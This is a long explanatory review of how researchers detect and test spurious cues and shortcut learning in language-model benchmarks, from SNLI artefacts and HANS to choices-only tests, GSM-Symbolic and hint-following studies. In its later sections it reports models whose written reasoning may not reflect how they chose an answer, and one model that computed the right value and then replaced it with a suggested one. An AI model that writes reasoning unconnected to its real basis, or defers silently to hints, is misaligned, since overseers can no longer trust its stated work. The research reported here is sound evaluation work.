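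The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For entailment, they often made the premise vaguer, such as by replacing "dog" with "animal". For neutral, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradiction, they used negation, or words such as "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity. Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for patterns like these that come from how a dataset was made. The instructions for SNLI may have contributed, because their sample entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", and similar words became signs of entailment in the data.

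Anyone with the labelled data can look for such words by counting. For each word *w* and label *l*, the tester calculates

*p*(*l*|*w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

If a word occurs in 200 hypotheses and 150 of them are contradictions, its contradiction share is 75%, compared with the third expected if three labels are equally common. A rare word can reach a high share by chance, so testers should set a minimum count or smooth the shares. Length is also worth checking, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

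In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural classifier on ten datasets, giving it the hypothesis without the premise. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label, and it scored 69% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 87%, while the best published result for a system given both sentences was 81%. On the other four it did no better than guessing the most common label. Those datasets may still contain cues, because the classifier may have been too weak to find them, and a test that hides the premise can't detect a cue such as the number of words the two sentences share.

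Poliak and colleagues also point out that a classifier might succeed by using facts about the world. One of the datasets includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A reader who knows some biology might guess that a science text supports it. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the classifier is using facts like this or quirks of the dataset.

To test whether models that read both sentences used the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into those their simple classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three such models scored 93% on the easy SNLI questions and 73% on the hard ones. The gap is consistent with reliance on the cues, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard questions. The hard questions may also be more difficult for other reasons. Discarding the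 easy questions doesn't produce a clean test either, because it can create new cues. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only with the other labels.

**Tracing a strong result to words such as "not".** *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) investigated a benchmark score that seemed too good. Each question in the benchmark gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In the best of 20 training runs, BERT chose the right warrant 77% of the time, compared with an average of 80% for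 untrained people.

Niven and Kao measured the coverage and productivity of each candidate cue. Coverage is the share of questions in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants. Productivity is the share of those questions in which the warrant with the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. Someone who chose the warrant with "not" when only one contained it, and guessed otherwise, would therefore score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test questions alone, where productivity was 52%, the same rule would score just under 52%. "Not" was the strongest single cue they found, but it can't explain a score of 77% by itself.

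They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75% and adding the claim raised it to 73%, so they added the two gains together and concluded that cues accounted for the entire 77%. This sum is not very convincing, because the gains come from the best runs of separately trained models and need not add up. Niven and Kao's second experiment provides better evidence. They mirrored the test so that each word in the warrants appeared equally often with both labels, and BERT's best score fell to 53%.

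Researchers trained each of these older models on more than a thousand labelled examples from the same source as the test, so the models could learn the test's artefacts. A current chat model usually answers benchmark questions without such training, so it would have to pick up a cue from its general training or from examples in the prompt.

### Answering from the options alone

The equivalent test for current models is to show them only the answer options from a multiple-choice benchmark, without the questions. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on three benchmarks this way. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a rule that always gave the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The paper found no evidence that memorised questions alone explained the models' accuracy. A preference for particular options explained only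 part of it, which suggests that the models also compared the options with each other.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC (grade-school science, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without written reasoning.

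All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer choices and not the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right this way, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was left out. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason helped only slightly. Choices-only scores were higher than in earlier studies, so models released since GPT-5 may do better still.

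On SuperGPQA, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. Their scores with the question are therefore poor evidence that they used it. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the models reasoned before answering, so testers who report a multiple-choice score should also report the score without the question under the same settings.

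**Legitimate inference.** A model that sees only the answer options, without the question, can choose correctly without using a spurious cue. If three options are false statements about spiders and rabbits and the fourth is true, a knowledgeable person would choose the true one. Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning texts from three models to see how the models had reached their answers to ARC items. The models recalled facts, eliminated false options, identified what the options had in common, and tried to guess the missing question. They also used shallow cues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

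Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the missing question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Much of the success therefore seems to come from inference that requires some of the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test.

This evidence depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and that the reasoning mentioned cues they had planted, such as duplicated options. These checks support using the reasoning as evidence, but a model could still choose an answer for one reason and write down another. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although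 no guess reproduced a question word for word.

A tester can separate these explanations in several ways:

- Ask the model to write down the question it infers, and compare it with the real one. A right answer to the wrong question suggests a cue or luck.
- Make the options more alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" as the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction, without having read the question, because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with "gas stove", the model got the item wrong.
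- Use questions written after the model's training ended, which it can't have memorised.
- Give the same options to a simple classifier that knows nothing about the subject. If it also beats chance on new questions, the options contain a statistical clue. If only a capable model does, knowledge or memory is more likely.

Even if a model clearly uses a shortcut in this test, it may not do so when it can see the question. The prompt told the models to use any strategy necessary, so they had to guess. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) addresses this with a contrast set, a second group of questions on which a model that ignored the question would do badly. The models' ranking hardly changed, which the paper interprets as evidence that none of them ranked where it did mainly by relying on the options. But comparing rankings can only detect a model that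 relies on the options more than the others do. If all the models relied on them equally, their scores could fall without changing the ranking.

### Predicting answers from short word sequences

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, searched for combinations of cues in 19 benchmarks on subjects such as causal reasoning, law, metaphor and moral judgement. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on part of each benchmark, chose the best settings on a second part, and tested it on a third. Its inputs were either the single words and two-word sequences in each prompt or measures of readability and vocabulary. The classifier can't reason about causes or the law, so any success must come from surface features.

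Because the benchmarks offered between two and seven possible answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the classifier's accuracy and *P*ₑ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A κ of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means it is always right. An accuracy of 60% gives a κ of 0.2 when there are two equally common answers, but 47% is enough when there are three.

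The classifier reached a κ above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. On two, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations, κ was consistently above 0.6. The spatial benchmark has three possible answers, so if they are equally common, a κ of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. Language models' scores were spread similarly on predictable and unpredictable benchmarks, so the predictable ones weren't obviously easier.

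That result describes only the benchmarks. To check whether models rely on the same features as the classifier, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected answers from 44 language models in 11 families, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. They then compared each model's accuracy on the items the classifier had predicted correctly with its accuracy on the rest. A model that relies on those features should do better on the first group.

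Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable items. After a correction for the number of families tested, the *p*-values were about 0.06 for Meta and OpenAI and 0.09 for Mistral AI and Writer, so none met the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five families. Many families had only two models tested on five benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

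Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence that models rely on cues inconclusive. The predictable items might just be easier, so a model that reasons properly would also do better on them. A model might also rely on cues that two-word sequences can't represent. Comparing the two groups is still an easy way to decide which benchmarks deserve an experiment.

### A list of cues to check

Word counts find only the cues that a tester thinks to count, but two classifications help broaden the search. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) groups cues in text into occurrence, style and concept. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews cues in prompts that contain worked examples, and adds position, overlap and relations among the options. The table combines the two classifications and gives an easy first check for each type of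 cue.

| Kind of cue | Example | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Word occurrence | "Not" appears more often in the right warrant | Count each word by label |
| Style | Formal reviews tend to give low ratings | Compare length and formality by label |
| Concept | Beers with a good aroma also get high ratings for how they feel in the mouth | Tag the topics and opinions, then count them by label |
| Position | The answer is usually near the start of the passage | Record where the right answers occur |
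| Overlap | Hypotheses that follow from a premise reuse its words | Measure the share of words in common |
| Contrast among options | One number is odd and the rest are even | Ask for an answer from the options alone |
| Order of examples | The model repeats the answer to the last worked example | Shuffle the examples and ask again |

Occurrence cues can also be groups of words or phrases. Zhou and colleagues planted cues in restaurant reviews and other texts. One cue was any of 15 phrases similar to "honestly", and another was the name of any country. The countries in the test were different from those in training, so a model could use the cue only if it had learned the category. BERT learned every type of cue they tried. On texts labelled by emotion, for instance, it scored 74% when the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway were paired with the same labels as in training, and 19% when the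 researchers reversed the pairing. Because the researchers planted the cues, the experiment shows that a model can learn them, but not how often they occur in real data.

Song and colleagues also distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model learns in training, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the examples in a prompt. Counting words in the prompt's examples can reveal a cue the model might acquire there, but not one it already had. For example, a model that strongly associates Bill Gates with founding Microsoft may call him its founder even when the text says only that he visited one of its buildings. The text's own statistics would not predict that error.

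Some entries in their review are not spurious cues in the sense used here. A preference for the first option, like the preference for "yes" in the grammar experiments, involves a cue only if the option's position correlates with the right answer. GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers at least half the time for the three most common shifts of the alphabet but less than 3% of the time for the others, which could just be a gap in ability.

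### Automated discovery

A person working through a list can still miss combinations of features, such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a pipeline that automates both the search and a first test of the model. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar small model with stronger pretraining, on MultiNLI and then tried the pipeline on both.

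1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words.
2. **Clean up.** The pipeline merges duplicates. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that doesn't. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
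3. **Test against the labels.** The pipeline runs every pattern on the 5,000 examples and looks for associations with a label. It keeps only those that also appear in a separate part of the sample, then selects the ten that score best on strength, frequency and precision.
4. **Screen the model.** It checks whether the model gives the associated label too often when the cue is present but that label is wrong.
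5. **Edit the cue out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the result. A cue passes if its removal significantly lowers the model's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

The pipeline measures association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Negation in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 2.86 for the contradiction label. About 53% of the examples with negation were contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of those without it.

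Nine of the ten cues passed the final test on BERT and six on RoBERTa. They included artefacts known from the 2018 studies, such as negation, length and shared words. Removing shared words lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. A full run cost less than $10 in model calls. The main burden is getting labelled data and the model's probabilities, and having someone read a sample of the edits.

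The difference between the two models is the clearest evidence here that a model may not use a predictive cue. All ten cues passed the screening step on RoBERTa, but only six passed when the pipeline edited them out. For three of the other four, removing the cue shifted RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points. The screening step compares existing examples with and without the cue. Pacchiardi and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues compared groups of questions in much the same way, so their comparisons could also have suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

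Ravuru and Srivastava give another, less convincing example. The cue with the highest odds ratio (10.01) paired a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis, and it failed the final test on both models. But this result is better described as undecided, because the pipeline had only 27 distinct edited examples for the cue, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two cues that passed on BERT with about 75 examples each.

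Some edits may also change the right answer. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits to inference examples and found five that had arguably done so, mostly towards neutral, though all five were borderline. If a tenth of the edits change the answer, and a model that responds correctly lowers its probability for the old label from 90% to 10% in those cases, the average would fall by 8 points without any reliance on the cue. That is about as much as it fell for negation. RoBERTa's small response to some of the same edits suggests that changed answers don't explain everything, but testers should recheck the edits for each cue before they trust a drop of this size.

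**Deciding what is spurious.** The pipeline also found strong associations in film reviews, where words such as "terrible" and "superb" had an average odds ratio of about 5. These words are not spurious, because they express the opinion that the model has to detect. The pipeline could test 13 word patterns on BERT, and none passed. The edits kept each review's overall opinion, which BERT evidently recognised from the remaining words.

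On online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten selected cues passed on both models when the pipeline removed cues that occurred together. Six of the cues involved words for religions, races or sexual orientations, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. An insult is often part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide whether this is a shortcut or a reasonable rule that the model applies too rigidly.

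The pipeline can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, so it covers words, lengths and overlap well but would miss many of the style and concept cues in the table. Ravuru and Srivastava verified cues only in small classifiers. They also applied the discovery steps to RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals helped predict which answer was preferred. They had no model to test at that stage, so these patterns are only candidates for what preference training might teach a chat model.

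## Testing whether a cue changes the answer

To find out whether a model uses a candidate cue, a tester can remove the cue, reverse it so that it points to a wrong answer, add it where it was absent, or vary its strength. Each edit also changes other things, such as the length of the question or how natural it sounds, so the tester needs a control, usually a second edit that makes the same incidental changes but leaves the cue unchanged.

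| Change | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Rewrite two sentences so that they share fewer words | Rewrite them just as heavily but keep the shared words |
| Reverse the cue | Keep the shared words but make the conclusion false | Use similar sentences whose conclusion is true, and give both kinds to people |
| Insert the cue | Add a phrase to the worked examples that have one label, and to test questions that have another | Add the phrase only to the examples, then only to the test questions |
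| Vary its strength | Mention a wrong answer in passing, then tell the model to rely on it | Use the same wording with the right answer |

Suppose removing a cue lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, while an irrelevant edit of the same length lowers it to 85%. The cue then accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point drop. If the model relies on the cue, its new errors should also shift towards the answer the cue predicts. Errors of every kind would suggest that an odd sentence confused the model instead.

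### Reversing the cue

In MultiNLI, when a hypothesis uses only words from its premise, the premise usually entails it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. A model could therefore do well on these examples by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap this way, without working out who did what to whom. To test whether models do this, the researchers built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that all have this overlap, but in which the premise entails the hypothesis only half the time.

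For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the tester swaps the nouns in the premise to get "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows. Every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment" both times. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, came close to this on passive sentences like these, with 100% accuracy when the hypothesis followed and 0% when it did not.

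The other kinds of sentence gave similar results. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test and at least 95% on each group of HANS pairs where entailment was the right answer. Where entailment was the wrong answer, BERT scored 16% if the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, 4% if it copied an unbroken stretch of them, and 16% if it copied a complete clause. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%, so scores this far below 50% suggest that BERT was following a consistent rule.

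People found HANS difficult too, but they did not favour the answer "entailment". Ninety-five crowd workers were right 75% of the time when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% when it did not. These figures exclude another 105 workers who got a control question wrong, so they describe careful readers. Three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS is an incomplete test of overlap because it contains no pairs without the cue. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, plain sentences of this kind would get the same scores. But when Ravuru and Srivastava edited out shared words in their removal test, BERT leaned less towards entailment. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that BERT used overlap.

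### Newer models and added phrases

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight later models on Shortcut Suite, a set of tests for six kinds of cue. Three come from HANS, and the others are negation, the position of the relevant text, and style.

GPT-4 had largely stopped relying on word overlap. On pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, and without worked examples, it scored 100% when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, 73.5% when it copied a stretch of the premise, and 80% when it copied a clause. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% on the same three groups.

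A score near zero doesn't always mean that a model uses the cue. Given three worked examples, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on all the HANS groups where entailment was the right answer and 0% on the rest. It also scored only 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI questions, about what always answering "entailment" would score if the three labels were equally common. It was probably giving nearly the same answer to every question. LLaMA2-Chat-70B had almost identical HANS scores with worked examples but scored 57.8% on the ordinary questions, so a constant answer can't explain its results.

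For the negation test, the researchers added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. But accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, in the position test, which added phrases such as "and red is red" five times. Odd extra text can evidently lower accuracy even without a "not". A better control would add "and green is green" once, in the same place as the negated phrase.

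Some of the additions may also have changed the right answer. They are supposed to be true regardless of the premise, so that the label stays the same. But two of the six phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are not logical truths, so a careful reader could answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't establish them. The style test has a similar risk because an automatic system rewrote premises in the English of the Bible, and a loose rewrite can change a sentence's meaning.

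Yuan and colleagues also examined the models' step-by-step explanations and sorted the errors into three types: distraction, disguised comprehension and logical fallacy. In one example, Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" means that the professor recommended them. It described the two sentences as syntactically identical and answered "entailment". These types describe only what the models wrote, so a tester would still need to change the overlap to show that it caused an error.

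### Planting a cue in the prompt

HANS tests for a cue that a model may have learned in training. A tester can also plant a new cue in the worked examples at the start of a prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), using GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The researchers' main tests used prompts with four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of the examples with one label, and added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that judges the review itself should ignore the trigger, but it will answer wrongly if it has linked the trigger to the first label.

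GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% with a trigger word, far below the 50% expected from guessing. OPT-13B's accuracy on another set fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the trigger word and to 62.3% with a trigger sentence.

This study has unusually good controls. When the trigger was in the examples but not in the test reviews, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in every case but one, where it rose by 6.4. When the trigger was in the test reviews but not in the examples, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large drops therefore depend on the trigger appearing in both, as we would expect if the model relied on the planted cue.

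More surprisingly, a trigger in one of a prompt's eight examples lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four of them. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence that models are very good at finding shortcuts. It also means the effect doesn't simply grow with the number of examples that support the cue, perhaps because a strange sentence stands out more when it appears once.

Tang and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy. With the word trigger on the second set of film reviews, the four OPT models lost 5.8, 0.8, 8.5 and 20.6 points, from smallest to largest. But with the sentence trigger on product reviews, the largest model lost the least (34.6 points, compared with 49 to 59 for the others). The trend may also have little to do with laziness. The trigger fits the examples as well as the intended rule does, so a model that learns better from examples may pick up either rule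 more readily.

Shortcut Suite partly confirms the trend. It tested three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat with and without ordinary worked examples, but didn't plant triggers. The table gives accuracy on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges the words of the premise but does not follow from it.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | No examples, with reasoning | Three examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
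| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40.0% | 75.3% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2% | 48.5% | 74.6% | 51.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7% | 3.6% | 69.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With three examples, larger LLaMA2 models did much worse than smaller ones when they answered immediately, but better when they reasoned first. Without examples or reasoning, size made little difference on this HANS group, while on the other two groups the 70B model did best and the 13B model worst. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts both with and without examples, but for LLaMA2 only the results with examples clearly support this. GPT-4's scores are also evidence against a general rule that more capable models rely more on overlap. Nobody appears to have repeated either test with models from 2025 or 2026.

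### Irrelevant changes to arithmetic problems

Some testers change a detail that should make no difference, without first choosing a specific cue to test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They tested 25 models, up to OpenAI's o1-preview.

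Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers suggest that the original problems may have leaked into the training data, making some answers familiar. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, which fits this explanation. But the new versions also have slightly more three-digit answers, so some may be a little harder. Two of the models added numbers of this length almost perfectly when tested separately, which makes arithmetic mistakes a less likely cause.

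Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the study had used the wrong significance test, as Mirzadeh and colleagues report in an appendix. The test compared the average of the 50 new sets with the score on the original 100 problems as if that score were exact. For example, Gemma2-27b, an open model from Google, scored 92% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points between sets. The standard error of that average is 2.56/√50, or 0.36 points, so the 3.7-point gap is about ten standard errors by this test. But the originals are also just one set of 100 problems, and a set that scores 3.7 points above average is only 1.4 standard deviations out, which is not unusual.

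Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions. A few drops are still large by the standard applied here to Gemma2-27b. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53% to 41.4%, more than three standard deviations. The evidence that new numbers alone lower accuracy is weak for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new versions.

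A second experiment, in which the researchers added a statement that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, had much larger effects. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

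Adding a clause makes a problem longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. The same study also made problems harder by adding one or two clauses that do affect the answer, which provides a useful comparison.

| Model | New names and numbers | One relevant clause added | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
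| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The two small models did poorly with any extra clause, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of irrelevance. But o1-preview handled two extra steps well and still lost 15 points when the clause was irrelevant. Neither length nor the number of steps can explain that loss. The loss is also about four times the standard deviation between sets, so the statistical objection doesn't apply.

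One possible cue is the presence of a number. Most school problems use every number they give, so a model could learn to use each one it finds. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest something similar, but they didn't test it directly or examine the training data. A minimal pair could help test it by comparing the original clause with one that says only that Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which is nearly as long but gives the model nothing to subtract.

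Some clauses are also open to interpretation. Another problem is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation isn't meant to affect the answer, but the word "if" makes it sound as though it does, and both o1 models subtracted the donated items. People normally expect the details of a question to be relevant, so some might make the same mistake. Without human scores on these problems, we can't tell how much of the loss counts as inconsistency in the sense used here.

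Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude more broadly that current models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. But the results with added clauses show only that the models often used information they should have ignored, which people can also do when they reason. The conclusion is also two years old, and no results on the added clauses seem to be available for current reasoning models. Those models' high scores on advanced mathematics don't establish whether they would ignore the clauses, since advanced problems rarely contain misleading information.

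### When the test has entered training

A good score on one of these tests means less once developers can train models on the test. Apple's researchers released the GSM-Symbolic templates and data in 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on those problems. A fair test today would need new templates with different kinds of irrelevant clauses.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to BERT's training data, built from the same templates as HANS but with different sentences. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups. BERT was therefore able to learn the distinctions, and its earlier failure wasn't due to a fixed limit of the architecture, though it may still have been using shortcuts after the added training.

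To check, the researchers repeated the training several times, leaving out a few templates each time. BERT did well on some of the missing kinds, scoring 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. But when the training left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, BERT got every one of them wrong. The training data still contained many passive sentences where the hypothesis didn't follow, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, associating the passive with that label. Training on all the templates would have hidden this.

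### Hints about the answer

The most direct cue a tester can add to a prompt is a suggested answer. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which planted cues biased models' written reasoning, though it still looked plausible. A tester who reads only the reasoning can therefore miss a hint's influence. Comparing answers with and without the hint avoids this problem.

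In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues use this comparison to classify an answer as shortcut reasoning if it is right with the hint and wrong without it. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and code. In some tests, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. In others, they first trained the models with a biased reward or on mathematics problems where the question's number was secretly the answer.

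A model can meet this criterion by chance. If it solves a problem half the time whether or not it sees a hint, it will be right with the hint and wrong without it in 25% of paired attempts. It will show the opposite pattern equally often, so a tester should count both and look at the difference. The criterion can also miss real reliance on a hint. A model that copies the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway will be right both times and count as reasoning properly.

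Zhang and colleagues used these labels mainly to study how to detect shortcut reasoning. They interrupted the models after each step, made them answer, and measured how concentrated the probabilities were. Models usually became confident earlier when they relied on a hint. For Qwen2.5-3B with the professor's hint, this measure ranked a shortcut answer above a genuine one 78% of the time in mathematics but only 64% in code, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure is a useful sign of a hint's influence, but it is too unreliable to replace comparing the answers.

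**Low rates in recent arithmetic tests.** Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier results. Each problem had three versions: the original, one with an intermediate value edited to change the right answer, and a placebo with an edit that kept the meaning the same. The prompt could also include a suggested answer, which stayed the same when the problem changed. A model that copied a correct suggestion would get the original right but the version with the new answer wrong.

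In one experiment, researchers pressed models to use the suggestion by appealing to authority, others' answers, or the convenience of a shortcut. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 used the shortcut in 5 of 50 cases, and DeepSeek's v4-flash never did. With neutral prompts, the researchers detected no shortcut use.

These rates are less reassuring than they look. The researchers counted a case as shortcut use only if the answer matched the suggestion and either the answer was wrong or the written reasoning mentioned the suggestion. This would miss any case where a model copied a correct suggestion without mentioning it, and 36 of the 50 suggestions were correct. All five of GLM-5.3's cases involved correct suggestions, so they counted only because its reasoning mentioned them, which a model can do without relying on the suggestion.

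The 14 wrong suggestions are a cleaner test, and neither model followed any of them. But a model that follows wrong suggestions 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of following none of the 14.

The accuracy figures from the same experiment are also consistent with silent copying. GLM-5.3 got 78% of the original problems right but only 56% of the edited ones, where the old suggestion no longer helped. In a run of 1,000 problems with neutral prompts, the two figures were almost equal (51.5% and 50.7%). V4-flash had a similar gap under pressure (44% and 22%), but not with neutral prompts. However, 50 problems is a small sample, and the older GLM-5.2 had an even larger gap with neutral prompts, so the edited problems may simply be harder for some models.

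**Why other tests find higher rates.** Pan and Pan got very different results when they told models to rely on a wrong value that they called "definitive". DeepSeek's v4-pro followed it in 12 of 12 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 6 of 6, Kimi K3 in 2 of 6, GLM-5.2 in 0 of 5, and v4-flash in 0 of 2. When the prompt only said that others had given the value as their answer, or asked the model to verify it, no model followed it in any of the 21 cases that could show an effect.

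The high rates in this experiment are poor evidence of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue because that cue accompanied right answers in the past. Here, the models were following an instruction to copy an answer. In one case, v4-pro worked out the right value and then replaced it with the one in the prompt.

The planted triggers and the hidden question numbers are closer to shortcut learning, since those models had seen the cue paired with a particular answer. Unsurprisingly, they relied on it more than GLM-5.3 relied on an unsupported suggestion. Rates can also differ because researchers include different cases. Pan and Pan note that a 2025 study of hints by Chen and colleagues included only cases where the hint had already changed the answer. That selection suits a study of whether models admit to using a hint, but it can't show how often hints change answers.

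The low rates suggest that these two models don't usually adopt a wrong answer just because the prompt recommends it. A larger test with only wrong suggestions would show this more convincingly. If a model followed none of 100 wrong suggestions, its true rate of following them would probably be below 3%.

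## A worked case: whether to walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026, a question with a misleading cue spread on social media. A user wants to wash their car, says the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported on 13 February that ChatGPT recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving, with a joke about washing the car by telekinesis.

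Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, then tested 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose driving on a single try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 chose it sometimes, and 33 never did. Ten tries give only a rough estimate, since a model that says "drive" 80% of the time has an 11% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.2 is newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite but never chose driving.

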